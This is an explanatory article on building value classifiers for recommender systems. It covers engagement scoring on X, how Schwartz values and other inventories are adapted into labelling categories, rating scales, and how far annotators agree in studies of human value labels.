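# Training content classifiers on human value labels for recommender systems

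## How feeds are ranked and what a value label adds

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a social media feed, a news site or a streaming service. Most large ones rank highest the items the person seems most likely to click, like, share or answer. Some researchers and services add a score for the values a post expresses, such as caring, tradition or respect for democratic rules. Human annotators read a sample of posts and judge which values each one conveys. A model trained on those judgements, or checked against them, then scores posts no annotator has seen. A platform or a user can use the scores to move posts up or down or filter them out.

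### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a broad design that many commercial recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the feed, a fast, fairly crude step called candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to between a few hundred and a few thousand. Ranking then scores each candidate for that user. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which compares items with one another, for instance to stop one topic or source from filling the screen.

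The score is based on predictions of behaviour. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that most platforms predict how a user will react to a post from how similar users have reacted to similar posts. The model looks for patterns in past clicks, likes and viewing times, and doesn't need a definition of a good post. Its predictions about individuals are poor. By Narayanan's figures, a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

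X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its main feed, so its version is easy to inspect. X (2026) describes a model that estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that the user will like it, reply, repost it, click on it, block its author, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

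Actions that suggest dislike, such as blocking, carry negative weights. After some adjustments, the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones.

The company added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the code. Take two invented posts and one user. In post A a woman writes that she drove three neighbours to their hospital appointments this week, and that nobody on her street should have to go alone. Post B is a complaint about a new parking rule. Suppose the model makes these predictions:

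| | Post A (hospital lifts) | Post B (parking rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Like term (× 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Reply term (× 5) | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.075 | 0.12 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it, because a reply weighs ten times as much as a like. A small chance of a report could reverse the order. A predicted probability of 0.0003 would lower post B's score by 0.07, to 0.05. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, so one actual report does not cancel 468 actual likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking. The weights also change, and by December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's thread on the latest release of the code.

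These predicted actions are called engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that users produce during ordinary use of a platform and that someone thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or others. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, and it is attractive because it is plentiful. Every post in the feed yields a reaction or the lack of one, while a company has to wait to learn whether a ranking keeps people loyal. The correlation can fail badly. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, but clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, and the company switched to predicted watch time.

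### What a value label records

Stray and colleagues also describe sources of data other than behaviour. Platforms run surveys; Facebook, for example, has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time. Platforms also use human annotation, in which people, often paid raters, judge items according to instructions. Annotation is expensive, so it covers far fewer items than behavioural data does, and the results can depend on who the raters are.

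A value label is an annotation that records a person's judgement of whether, or how strongly, an item of content expresses a named value. Value expression is the extent to which the item conveys that value. A classifier is a model that assigns categories or scores to content. Its estimate of the label a person would give an item is the item's value score.

Researchers can train a classifier on a large set of labelled posts, or they can give a large language model written definitions and use human labels only to check its answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson et al., 2026) takes the second approach. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o definitions of 19 values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, along with two examples they had coded by hand. The model rated each post from 0 to 6 on every value. A 6 means the post strongly reflects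 the value, and a 0 means the value is absent or the post contradicts it.

Suppose a classifier gives post A a 5 for caring and post B a 0. If a platform adds 0.01 to the ranking score for each point of caring, post A rises from 0.075 to 0.125, just above post B. The ranking system needs little change, since many ranking scores already combine predicted reactions with other signals, such as the credibility of a source. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-ordered posts from X's feed by values alone, with a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. In their example, a user who wants more caring sets its weight to 1, so a post with a caring score of 6 gains six points. Another user, who prefers achievement and dominance, sets caring to −1, and the same post drops to the bottom.

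The label on Post A records only the values the post expresses, which annotators can judge from the text. It doesn't show whether the author holds those values, since she could write the same words out of devotion to her neighbours or to gain a reputation for it. It also doesn't show the reader's values, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used one with 57 items. They add that people may not want their feeds to match their personal values. For example, someone who cares little about achievement may still want to hear of a colleague's promotion.

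Whether seeing post A is good for the reader is a further question. The post might prompt one person to offer a lift and leave another, whose sick father lives abroad, feeling guilty. Stray and colleagues raise a more serious case, a user with an eating disorder who has said that they want dieting videos. Only evidence about how posts affect people can settle these questions, and annotators don't provide that evidence even if they agree perfectly about what every post expresses.

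### The case for explicit values

Companies were building classifiers from human judgements well before anyone tried to cover a whole system of basic values. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, called the practice "values engineering" and found a common pattern in their case studies. Designers identify a kind of content that worries them, such as clickbait. They operationalise it, usually by training a model on human-labelled examples, and then adjust the recommender to show users less or more of it. Yahoo and Facebook first used dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back, to reduce clickbait. Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers on human-labelled clickbait, which worked better than hand-designed measures alone. Twitter tested a "toxicity" model from Jigsaw as part of a measure of healthy conversation, although such models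 can misclassify remarks in ways that depend on race and gender.

The 2021 paper criticises values engineering mainly for being reactive. Each problem needs its own research, dataset and model, which takes months if not years, and the work often starts after the problem has become widespread. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, switching the metric from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers also deal with the problems they can see, which favours their own social circles and moral views.

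In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues widened the range by merging four earlier compilations of values and risks. They then revised the list with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. They argued that a list of harms would not be enough, because a recommender also needs an objective, some quantity to maximise. A rule against false news, for example, does not determine which true news to show. Their worked example is political diversity in a news service. Raters say whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, a model learns to predict their answers, and the recommender uses the predictions in its ranking.

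*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) argues that any ranking formula encodes a notion of which content or behaviour is good, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Likes and replies record an individual's reactions. Platforms supplement them with surveys and other models, but they test changes to the formula against figures such as daily active users, which count individuals who choose to come back. On this account, the formulas mainly reflect the values of personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Platforms also act on wider concerns, but mostly in response to particular failures, and reducing misinformation is a small part of what a thriving democracy needs.

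The claim that engagement ranking embeds values can mean that the formula serves a value, because its designers aim at users' enjoyment, or that the feed fills up with posts that express a value. The evidence for these two claims differs. The value a feed serves can also differ from the value its posts express. For example, a feed might serve stimulation by showing furious posts about injustice, which express concern for other people.

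Bernstein and colleagues are surely right that somebody has to choose what goals the formula serves. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently gave no credit for pausing over a post, whereas the August 2026 weights include 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. It is less clear that the choice favours users. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that companies tune feeds for session length and return visits because they can sell that attention, putting advertisers ahead of users. Engagement can also conflict with users' own values. Bernstein and colleagues cite research in which Americans valued positive emotions and mostly posted positive content, yet were more likely to share posts full of anger, disgust or fear. A Stanford-led study of X's feed, described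 in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), likewise found that the ranking treats outrage as a sign of interest.

An experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about which values feeds express. They asked people to tell a feed ranked by a single value from X's ordinary ranking of the same pool of posts. Participants picked correctly 68% of the time on average for the values Schwartz groups under openness to change, which include stimulation, and 86% of the time for the group that includes caring. The researchers suggest that X's ranking may have already selected for stimulation, so that ranking by it again changed little, or that people may find caring easier to recognise. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

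Bernstein and colleagues want to write societal values directly into the ranking objective. Social scientists have spent decades turning vague concepts into survey scales and codebooks, which are written definitions and rules for applying a category, and the group argues that these are now precise enough for a language model to follow. They propose finding a construct that measures the value, translating it into a model, testing the model against human annotations and building it into the ranking. One example is support for partisan violence, which is part of a measure of antidemocratic attitudes. The instructions define the term and ask the model for a rating from 1 to 3. A post with none of the listed features gets 1. A post that does not support violence but contains partisan name-calling, or emotion or exaggeration, gets 2. A post gets 3 only if it supports violence and has both of the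 other features. As written, a calm call for violence without insults fits none of the ratings, so even a careful translation from concept to rule can miss what might be the worst posts.

Explicit scores would at least let people argue about the values in a feed, as the same group points out in Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023). The group also predicts that feeds could improve on several values at once, since nobody has yet modelled those values directly. Its own examples give some reason to doubt this. When Facebook favoured interaction between friends, misinformation spread further. When it downranked posts that users considered bad for the world, people used Facebook less, and the company cancelled the change. Downranking common sources of misinformation may bury material that part of the public trusts and wants. Engagement ranking may help marginalised groups find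 one another while making it easier to harass them. Bernstein and colleagues do not say who should settle such conflicts. They consider giving users the controls, but few people change default settings, so someone would still have to choose the defaults.

The stages are the same whoever chooses the values. Researchers or a platform pick the value categories and define them. Annotators apply the definitions to a sample of posts, and the labels are used to train or test a classifier. The classifier scores the candidate posts, and a formula combines the scores with the value weights to rank them. People then read the feed, which may change what they feel, believe or do. Early choices about definitions and labels can affect the final ranking. For example, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues define caring as devotion to the people one cares about. An annotator who thinks that three neighbours don't count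 as such people will give post A a low score for caring, which may leave it below the complaint about parking.

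## Turning values into labelling categories

Before annotators can label posts for a value such as caring, researchers have to decide what counts as caring, whether to judge single posts or whole feeds, and how many levels of caring to use. They usually start from an existing list of values in psychology or political science. Most of these lists describe people or countries, so they have to be adapted to text.

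### Schwartz's circle

For Schwartz, values are broad standards of good and bad that hold across situations, at work as much as among friends. His refined theory has 19 of them in four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face | Self-transcendence |
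| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values conflict. For example, someone who spends every evening working towards a promotion (achievement) has less time for a sick friend (caring). The borders between groups are not sharp, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues list humility under conservation in their table of values but under self-transcendence in their results.

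They chose this system because it covers the main conflicts between values. A complete list of values would be unmanageable, since one collection they cite has more than 200,000 values, rights and duties. They expect most specific values to be special cases of the system's 19. They also note that researchers have tested the theory in many populations, and that people's general value priorities predict how they cooperate, vote and deal with other groups.

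However, if neighbouring values on the circle share a motivation, raters may struggle to tell them apart. A post celebrating an election win could express achievement, dominance or both.

The evidence for the theory also concerns people rather than posts. The circle describes conflicts between a person's priorities, and posts may not follow the same pattern. For example, a salesman can boast of a record bonus and say in the same sentence that he gave it to a food bank, which expresses both achievement and universal concern.

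The definitions also vary in how much they help raters. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues defined dominance for their participants as "influence and the right to command", which a rater could apply to a text, but they defined humility only as "being humble" and hedonism only as "hedonism".

### Building a library of 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) aimed for breadth instead. Their browser extension, also called Alexandria, re-orders a user's X feed by values the user picks from a library. They built the library from six published lists. Three are general: Milton Rokeach's value survey, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The other three, which concern online media, are the 2022 list of recommender values revised with the Partnership on AI, a list based on a survey of Reddit users, and a list drawn from tourism marketing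 posts and replies on the Chinese platform Weibo. The paper gives the total as 145 values, although the counts in its appendix add up to 146.

Two members of the team reviewed every value separately and then settled their differences. A value had to pass three tests:

- It had to refer to the content of a post. "Control over your recommender" failed because it describes a platform.
- A reader had to be able to identify it from one post. "Diversity of content" failed.
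- Its label could not depend heavily on the individual. "Personal preferences" failed, and the team left it to ordinary personalisation.

That left 111 values. The team then removed platform-specific details from the definitions. The Weibo study, for example, had defined "caring for others" in terms of users' reactions to certain posts by tourism organisations. The adapted version reads "users express their concerns for others, such as their health and happiness". Otherwise the team kept the original wording, to respect what its authors meant.

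Keeping the wording was a problem for several definitions that are poorly suited to texts. Hofstede's dimensions compare countries, and the library defines individualism as "the degree to which individuals are integrated into groups". A rater can't tell from this whether a post praising independence should score high or low. The category "Spam, Reposts, Bots" covers posts that comment on the presence of spam, reposts or bots, so a user who turns it down to get rid of spam may instead see fewer complaints about spam. A language model may guess the intended meaning from the category's name, but then its label isn't based on the written definition.

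The last step merged overlapping values. The team collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds, had a language model label them for all 111 values, and sampled 100 posts per value. For each pair of values, they computed Pearson's correlation, which here measures how consistently the two occur in the same posts. If it was 0.6 or higher, they kept the first value and dropped the second, which left 78 values. For instance, they dropped "happiness" because it correlated strongly with "cheerful".

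Two values that correlate at 0.6 are far from identical, since each accounts for only about a third (0.36) of the variation in the other. The order of the list can also change which values survive. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.62, B and C at 0.62, and A and C at 0.3. If A comes first, B is dropped and A and C survive, but if B comes first, A and C are dropped and only B survives. The correlations also depend on what X was showing those 100 people and on how the model labelled it. Kolluri and colleagues accept that merging may join values that some people would keep separate, but defend this as a tradeoff for a list that users can manage.

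More than 97% of the labelled posts expressed at least one of the 78 values. That is good coverage, but a long list of broad categories would probably achieve it whichever values it included.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that the library does not record which values conflict, although any ranking has to favour some over others. The objection is fair, but their own ranking formula does not use the circle either. The circle helps users think about the trade-off, but they set each weight separately, so they can turn up achievement and caring together.

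### What no single post can have

The first two tests exclude any value that is a property of a feed, a community or a platform. Of the 29 values on the Reddit list, 20 failed the tests, more than from any other source. One of those 20 was the size of a community. Much of what people value in an online community is apparently not visible in any one message.

Diversity is the clearest example of a value that labels on individual posts can't capture, because it depends on the whole feed. Ten posts can each be thoughtful and still all come from the same newspaper. The library does contain a value called "diversity", but it means appreciating and respecting cultural differences. Turning it up brings more posts that praise diversity, which could make the feed more uniform. Labels on posts can't capture user control either, although Alexandria's sliders do give users some control over their feeds.

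The appendix lists accuracy as an example of a dropped value, because it requires fact-checking beyond the post, yet the final library includes it as "ensuring the correctness and reliability of information". An annotator who sees only the post can tell that it cites figures or insists on the truth, but not whether the figures are right. A false post that sounds confident could therefore score well on accuracy.

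Annotators could judge sets of posts instead, as in the news example, where raters assess the range of perspectives in a group of articles. This is much harder at scale. In one experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built 20-post feeds from pools of about 270 posts. There are roughly 10^30 ways to choose 20 posts from 270, so a model would have to learn from a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

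### Two narrower inventories

Other researchers start from a particular social problem. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took eight anti-democratic attitudes from a political science study with 32,059 participants:

- partisan animosity, which is dislike of people who back the other party
- support for undemocratic practices that help one's own party
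- support for violence against the other side
- willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates from one's own party
- opposition to bipartisanship, meaning cooperation between the parties
- social distrust, which extends to people in general
- social distance, or reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of facts that suit the other party

The original survey asked people about their own views, such as whether their party should reject the results of elections it loses. Jia and colleagues adapted it by rating how far each post would promote the attitude in its audience. The label is therefore a prediction about other readers, rather than a record of the values a reader can find expressed in the text. Two of the researchers rated the posts from the text alone, so their codebook relies on cues in the wording.

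The same cues recur across most of the eight attitudes. For partisan animosity, the rater looks for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post gets 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one and 3 if it has both. For both opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust, the rater looks for name-calling or terms that reduce trust, and for emotion or exaggeration. These two attitudes have different definitions, but a rater who follows the cues must give a post the same rating for both. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24, which Jia and colleagues used to re-rank feeds in experiments.

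Jigsaw, a technology unit within Google, was interested in how people talk to one another. Its Perspective API, a service that scores comments, began as a detector of toxic language. Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging" attributes, which mark conversation that may help people understand each other across divides. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, who used these scores to re-rank feeds, give definitions that amount to the following:

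| Attribute | What the comment does |
|---|---|
| Affinity | Refers to interests, motives or outlooks the author shares with others |
| Compassion | Shows concern, empathy or support for other people's feelings |
| Curiosity | Asks questions or seeks clarification to understand a person or idea |
| Nuance | Brings in several points of view, or adds useful detail or context |
| Personal story | Uses a personal experience to support a statement |
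| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation |
| Respect | Shows deference or appreciation, or acknowledges another person's validity |

The service also scores negative attributes, including insult, alienation and moral outrage. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but 11,973 comments labelled for some of the attributes are public.

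*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how that set came about. The team started with more than 20 concepts and tried them on crowd workers in two pilot studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the concepts in the first pilot and from 0.12 to 0.43 after the team refined the definitions, which is better but still low. They kept six concepts and hired annotators through a staffing agency. During training, they changed the wording further in response to the annotators' comments.

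Small changes in the wording of a definition can change how a post is labelled. In the 2024 paper, respect means courtesy towards views that differ from those of the post's author. The 2026 definition also includes appreciation of other people. A post thanking nurses would count as respect under the 2026 definition, but under the 2024 one only if it mentioned a disagreement.

### Rating scales

The simplest scale has two levels, present and absent. The *Alexandria* preprint (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels. Under its prompt, a post scores 0 if it does not reflect the concept or the case is unclear, 1 if it reflects the concept weakly and 2 if it reflects it strongly. The Schwartz ratings of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues run from 0 to 6.

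On a two-level scale, post A from the previous section, about the hospital lifts, and a weather report that ends "take care, everyone" may both count as caring and so get the same score. On Alexandria's scale, post A might get 2 and the weather report 1. On the longer scale, they might get 5 and 1.

More levels allow a finer ranking but require more judgment from raters. The longer scale defines 1 as slight and 6 as strong, so raters have to decide for themselves what separates a 3 from a 4. The ranking formula then treats every step as equal. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a 4 for security counts as much as a 1 for tradition.

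Jia and colleagues also use three levels, but they score partisan animosity by the number of cues present, not by how strong the animosity is, so a mild jibe with a little exaggeration gets a 3 while a vicious partisan insult in calm language gets a 2.

The longer scale gives 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts unrelated to it. A post mocking people for helping their neighbours therefore gets the same score for caring as a complaint about parking, and a user who gives caring more weight can't move the mocking post below the complaint. A scale with negative numbers would allow this, but annotators would then have to judge opposition to a value as well as support for it.

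### One post under different categories

Suppose the woman in post A adds a sentence: the clowns in the governing party who cancelled the hospital bus should be ashamed of themselves. A rater might label the two versions like this:

| Category | Post A | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Caring (Schwartz, 0 to 6) | 5 | 5 |
| Interpersonal conformity (Schwartz, 0 to 6) | 0 | 0 |
| Compassion (Perspective) | Present | Present |
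| Personal story (Perspective) | Present | Present |
| Moral outrage (Perspective) | Absent | Present |
| Insult (Perspective) | Absent | Present |
| Anti-democratic attitudes (total, 8 to 24) | 8 | At least 17 |

The insult does not change the post's Schwartz scores. It violates interpersonal conformity, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues define as avoiding upsetting or harming other people, but the score for that value was already 0 and can't go lower. With the Perspective attributes, the effect depends on whether the ranking uses the negative ones. In the 2026 experiment by Stray and colleagues, one ranking used only positive attributes and another also subtracted the negative ones. The insult would clearly count against the post in the second ranking, but in the first it would matter only if it lowered one of the positive scores, such as respect.

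The anti-democratic total changes most. Name-calling and emotion together score 3 each for partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust. They score 2 each for undemocratic practices and partisan violence, although the woman supports neither. Emotion alone scores at least 2 for biased evaluation of facts, and the remaining two attitudes score at least 1 each, bringing the total to at least 17. The codebook correctly captures hostility between parties. But the woman is also holding a government to account for cancelling a bus, which is an ordinary part of democracy, and the codebook has no category for that.

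The narrower lists have other gaps. If her next post describes how she keeps up her late mother's Easter customs, a Schwartz rater can give it a 6 for tradition. None of the eight attitudes covers it, and the bridging attributes cover it only if she tells the story to support some other point.

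## How annotators label posts and how far they agree

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from real X feeds for the 19 Schwartz values, and found that two people reading the same post often saw different values in it. Low agreement limits what a classifier can learn from the labels. However, some statistics make agreement look lower than others do, and the remedy depends on why the raters disagree.

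### Choosing the posts

In May 2024 the researchers recruited 281 X users who roughly matched the US population in age, ethnicity, gender and party. Each installed a browser extension that downloaded posts from their For You feed, which X's algorithm fills, and their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they have chosen. The extension collected 265,442 posts. The researchers removed duplicates, posts without English text, private and deleted posts, and replies to posts that the feed didn't show, which left 142,652.

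GPT-4o then screened the posts further, removing those that seemed hard to understand and then 1,937 with sexual, violent or derogatory content, which left 87,446. It also gave each remaining post a rough rating from 0 to 6 on every value. The researchers then drew one post for each user and each value from those the model had rated 4 or higher on that value, because a purely random sample would have contained few posts about rare values. The final set has 5,211 posts with human ratings.

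These posts are probably easier to label than those in an ordinary feed, because the comprehensibility check removed 37% of the posts that reached it, the ones raters would have had most trouble with. The check was also rough, since the model matched the majority verdict of three researchers on only about 70% of a sample.

The model's ratings served only to select posts, but they also allow an early comparison with human ratings. Human raters gave preservation of nature an average of 3.1 on posts the model had flagged for it and 0.5 on the others. For humility, the averages were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Either the model or the raters rated humility inconsistently, or they applied different criteria.

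### Rating them

For the ratings, 1,276 people began an online survey. The researchers dropped those who quit or failed two simple attention checks, such as typing a number shown in a picture, which left 1,079 people, who each rated 30 posts.

Raters first practised on four invented posts, each written to express a particular value clearly, and couldn't go on until they had picked the right answer. They then took a gating test on four more posts, which either plainly contained or plainly lacked self-directed actions or face (concern for one's public image). Anyone with fewer than two correct answers had to stop. This is a low bar, because someone guessing would pass 69% of the time if each question had two possible answers.

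Rating 19 values separately for 30 posts would take 570 judgements, so the survey used a branching tree. Raters first decided whether a post was about outcomes for oneself or for others, then which of Schwartz's four groups it expressed, and then rated individual values from 0 to 6. They skipped every branch they had not marked, which saves time but can turn one disagreement into several. Suppose one rater decides that post A, about the hospital lifts, has nothing to do with self-transcendence. That rater never sees the questions on caring, dependability, universal concern, nature or tolerance, and so may differ from the next rater on several of them.

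Annotators earned $15 for about an hour of work, or 50 cents per post rating. This slightly overstates the cost of a rating, because the hour also covered training and 25 extra questions that the researchers used to adapt predictions to individual raters. The median post had six raters, so its labels cost about $3, and pay for the whole set came to about $16,000. The 87,446 screened posts were a single snapshot of 281 people's feeds. Labelling all of them this way would have cost roughly $260,000, which a platform could afford once but not for every new post.

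### How far the raters agreed

Each rater's answers rank the 19 values from the one the post expresses most to those it does not express at all. Epstein and colleagues compared these rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which averaged 0.201 between two raters of the same post and was 0.260 between one rater and the consensus (the average of everyone else's ratings, rounded to whole numbers). Averaging cancels some of individual raters' quirks, and the correlation with the consensus rose as more raters contributed to it, but it stayed low.

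They also computed the mean absolute error (MAE) for each value, which here is the average distance between one rater's score and the mean of the other raters' scores. Over all values it was 1.11 points. Caring and humility had the largest errors and personal security the smallest. The table sets these errors, measured on 1,496 of the posts, beside the average rating each value received on posts that the model had not flagged for it:

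| Value | Average rating on unflagged posts | MAE between a rater and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Caring | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Dependability | 1.24 | 1.51 |
| Hedonism | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Universal concern | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Resources | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Dominance | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Personal security | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The errors are mostly larger for values that raters used more. The five values with the highest average ratings also have the five largest errors, and the four with the lowest averages have the four smallest, in the same order. Epstein and colleagues instead read the errors as a measure of how subjective each value is.

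The small error for personal security doesn't by itself show that raters agree about it, because a value that almost always gets a 0 will have a small error even if the few higher ratings are random. Suppose raters ignored the text and gave personal security a 4 on a random 5% of posts and a 0 on the rest. The average rating would be 0.2 and the MAE would be 0.38, close to the real figures. The real raters did better than this, since they scored personal security three times as high on the posts the model had flagged.

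### What each statistic counts

Rank correlation has the opposite problem, because it can make near-agreement look like total disagreement. Here are four invented pairs of raters, each judging one post on 19 values:

| Ratings | Rank correlation | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives a 1 to one value, but not the same one, and 0 to the rest | −0.06 | 0.11 |
| Each gives a 6 to one value, but not the same one, and 0 to the rest | −0.06 | 0.63 |
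| One gives caring 6 and tolerance 4, the other gives them 3 and 2, and both give 0 to the rest | 1 | 0.26 |
| Both give 0 to everything | Undefined | 0 |

In the top row, the raters agree that the post expresses almost nothing and differ by one point on two values, yet their correlation is slightly below zero, the value for two unrelated rankings. The correlation is the same when the two raters see strong but different values. When both raters give only zeros, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, so Epstein and colleagues had to exclude such pairs. For these reasons, they call the measure extremely conservative and advise using it to compare models and people rather than as an absolute grade. One clear advantage, shown in the third row, is that the measure is unaffected by some people's habit of giving higher numbers than others.

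So 0.201 exaggerates the disagreement on posts that express little. The disagreement still matters, because the MAE is 1.11 points even with many easy zeros included. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who reused 4,503 of these posts to check their own labels, report a root mean squared error of 1.74 between individual raters and the consensus. This measure squares each distance before averaging, so large misses count for more. A rater who is exactly right on one post and four points off on another has an MAE of 2 but a root mean squared error of 2.8. The sets of posts differ, but the gap between 1.11 and 1.74 suggests that raters are often close to the consensus and sometimes far from it.

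To favour caring, a feed has to rank posts by how much caring they express, and neither figure quite measures agreement on that ranking. The correlation compares the order of values within one post. Two raters might disagree about whether post A expresses more caring or more dependability and still agree that it expresses more caring than nine other posts.

Many researchers use statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance. The best known is kappa:

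kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and chose the most prominent of ten Schwartz values. They chose the same value 62.4% of the time. With the ten values used about equally often, random choices would match 10% of the time, so kappa is (0.624 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 0.582. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters who mark personal security on a random 5% of posts would agree on whether the value is present 90.5% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

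Those Russian texts were unusually clear, since the researchers kept only those that two language models had already labelled with the same value. The annotators could also consult a guide with definitions and examples. They still disagreed on more than a third of the texts, often where a neighbouring value was also plausible.

Agreement varies widely on less selected texts. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes a collection of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Its 66 annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486, ranging from 0.340 to 0.680 by language. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five people labeled 50 short answers from a Dutch survey on energy policy, and their kappa for values was 0.014, which is close to chance. That figure is a weak guide to other settings because the study used so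 few people and texts.

Studies differ on which values annotators dispute. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) examined four annotators who had marked which of eight values lay behind a set of arguments. Measured by kappa, the four agreed most on dependability, one of the most disputed values in the X data. Agreement was moderate on caring and only fair on achievement. The researchers suggest that achievement is more subjective than universal concern because it is tied to personal goals, while universal concern rests on widely shared principles. Their kappas give this little support, since both values fall in the "fair" band. The two studies differ in their texts, scale and statistic, so neither can show which values are subjective in general.

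### Why raters disagree

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. There are at least four possible causes, and they leave different traces:

| Cause | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired rater clicks 0 for everything | The rater misses obvious cases, or answers differently when the same post returns |
| Ambiguous post | "Well done, everyone" may be praise or sarcasm | Raters split on this post but not on similar ones, and agree once they see the thread |
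| Unclear category | Nobody has said whether neighbours count for caring | The same split appears on many posts, and a better definition reduces it |
| Different outlook | One reader sees tradition in a Christmas greeting, another only politeness | Raters keep to their answers after discussion, and the answers go with other facts about them |

Attention checks like those in the X study catch careless raters who aren't reading at all, but not those who skim. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points to a better check, which is to mix in items on which nobody could reasonably disagree. A rater who gets those right can differ on harder items without being suspected of carelessness.

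Another way to test for carelessness is to repeat items. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar pairs of AI-written answers were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Each annotator's judgments were highly consistent, but annotators agreed with one another much less about similarity of meaning (alpha 0.329) than about similarity of form (0.606). Carelessness would have lowered agreement on both. Dobrinoiu and colleagues' five annotators likewise agreed much less about the values in each answer (kappa 0.014) than about its topic (0.514).

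Other raters are less consistent. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and on a set of 250 texts the correlations between their scores all fell between -0.24 and 0.24. When two of them scored the set again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.678. This was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). The low initial correlations may partly reflect the choice of texts, some of which had first scores more than 50 points apart. Even so, most of the initial disagreement did not come from deep differences in outlook.

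*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate mistakes from real differences for each label. Annotators judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and wrote a reason for each label. In a second round they reviewed the reasons, including their own, without being asked to agree. A label stood, even beside a conflicting one, if at least one annotator who had given it still accepted their own reason for it. Otherwise, the researchers counted it as an error. The method requires a second round of work, and a stubborn annotator could defend a mistake, but it doesn't count a label as an error just because few annotators chose it.

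Epstein and colleagues report no such second round and no test of whether raters repeat their own answers. They have some evidence that carelessness does not explain all the disagreement, because a model given a person's answers to the 25 extra questions predicted that person's ratings better than a model of the consensus did.

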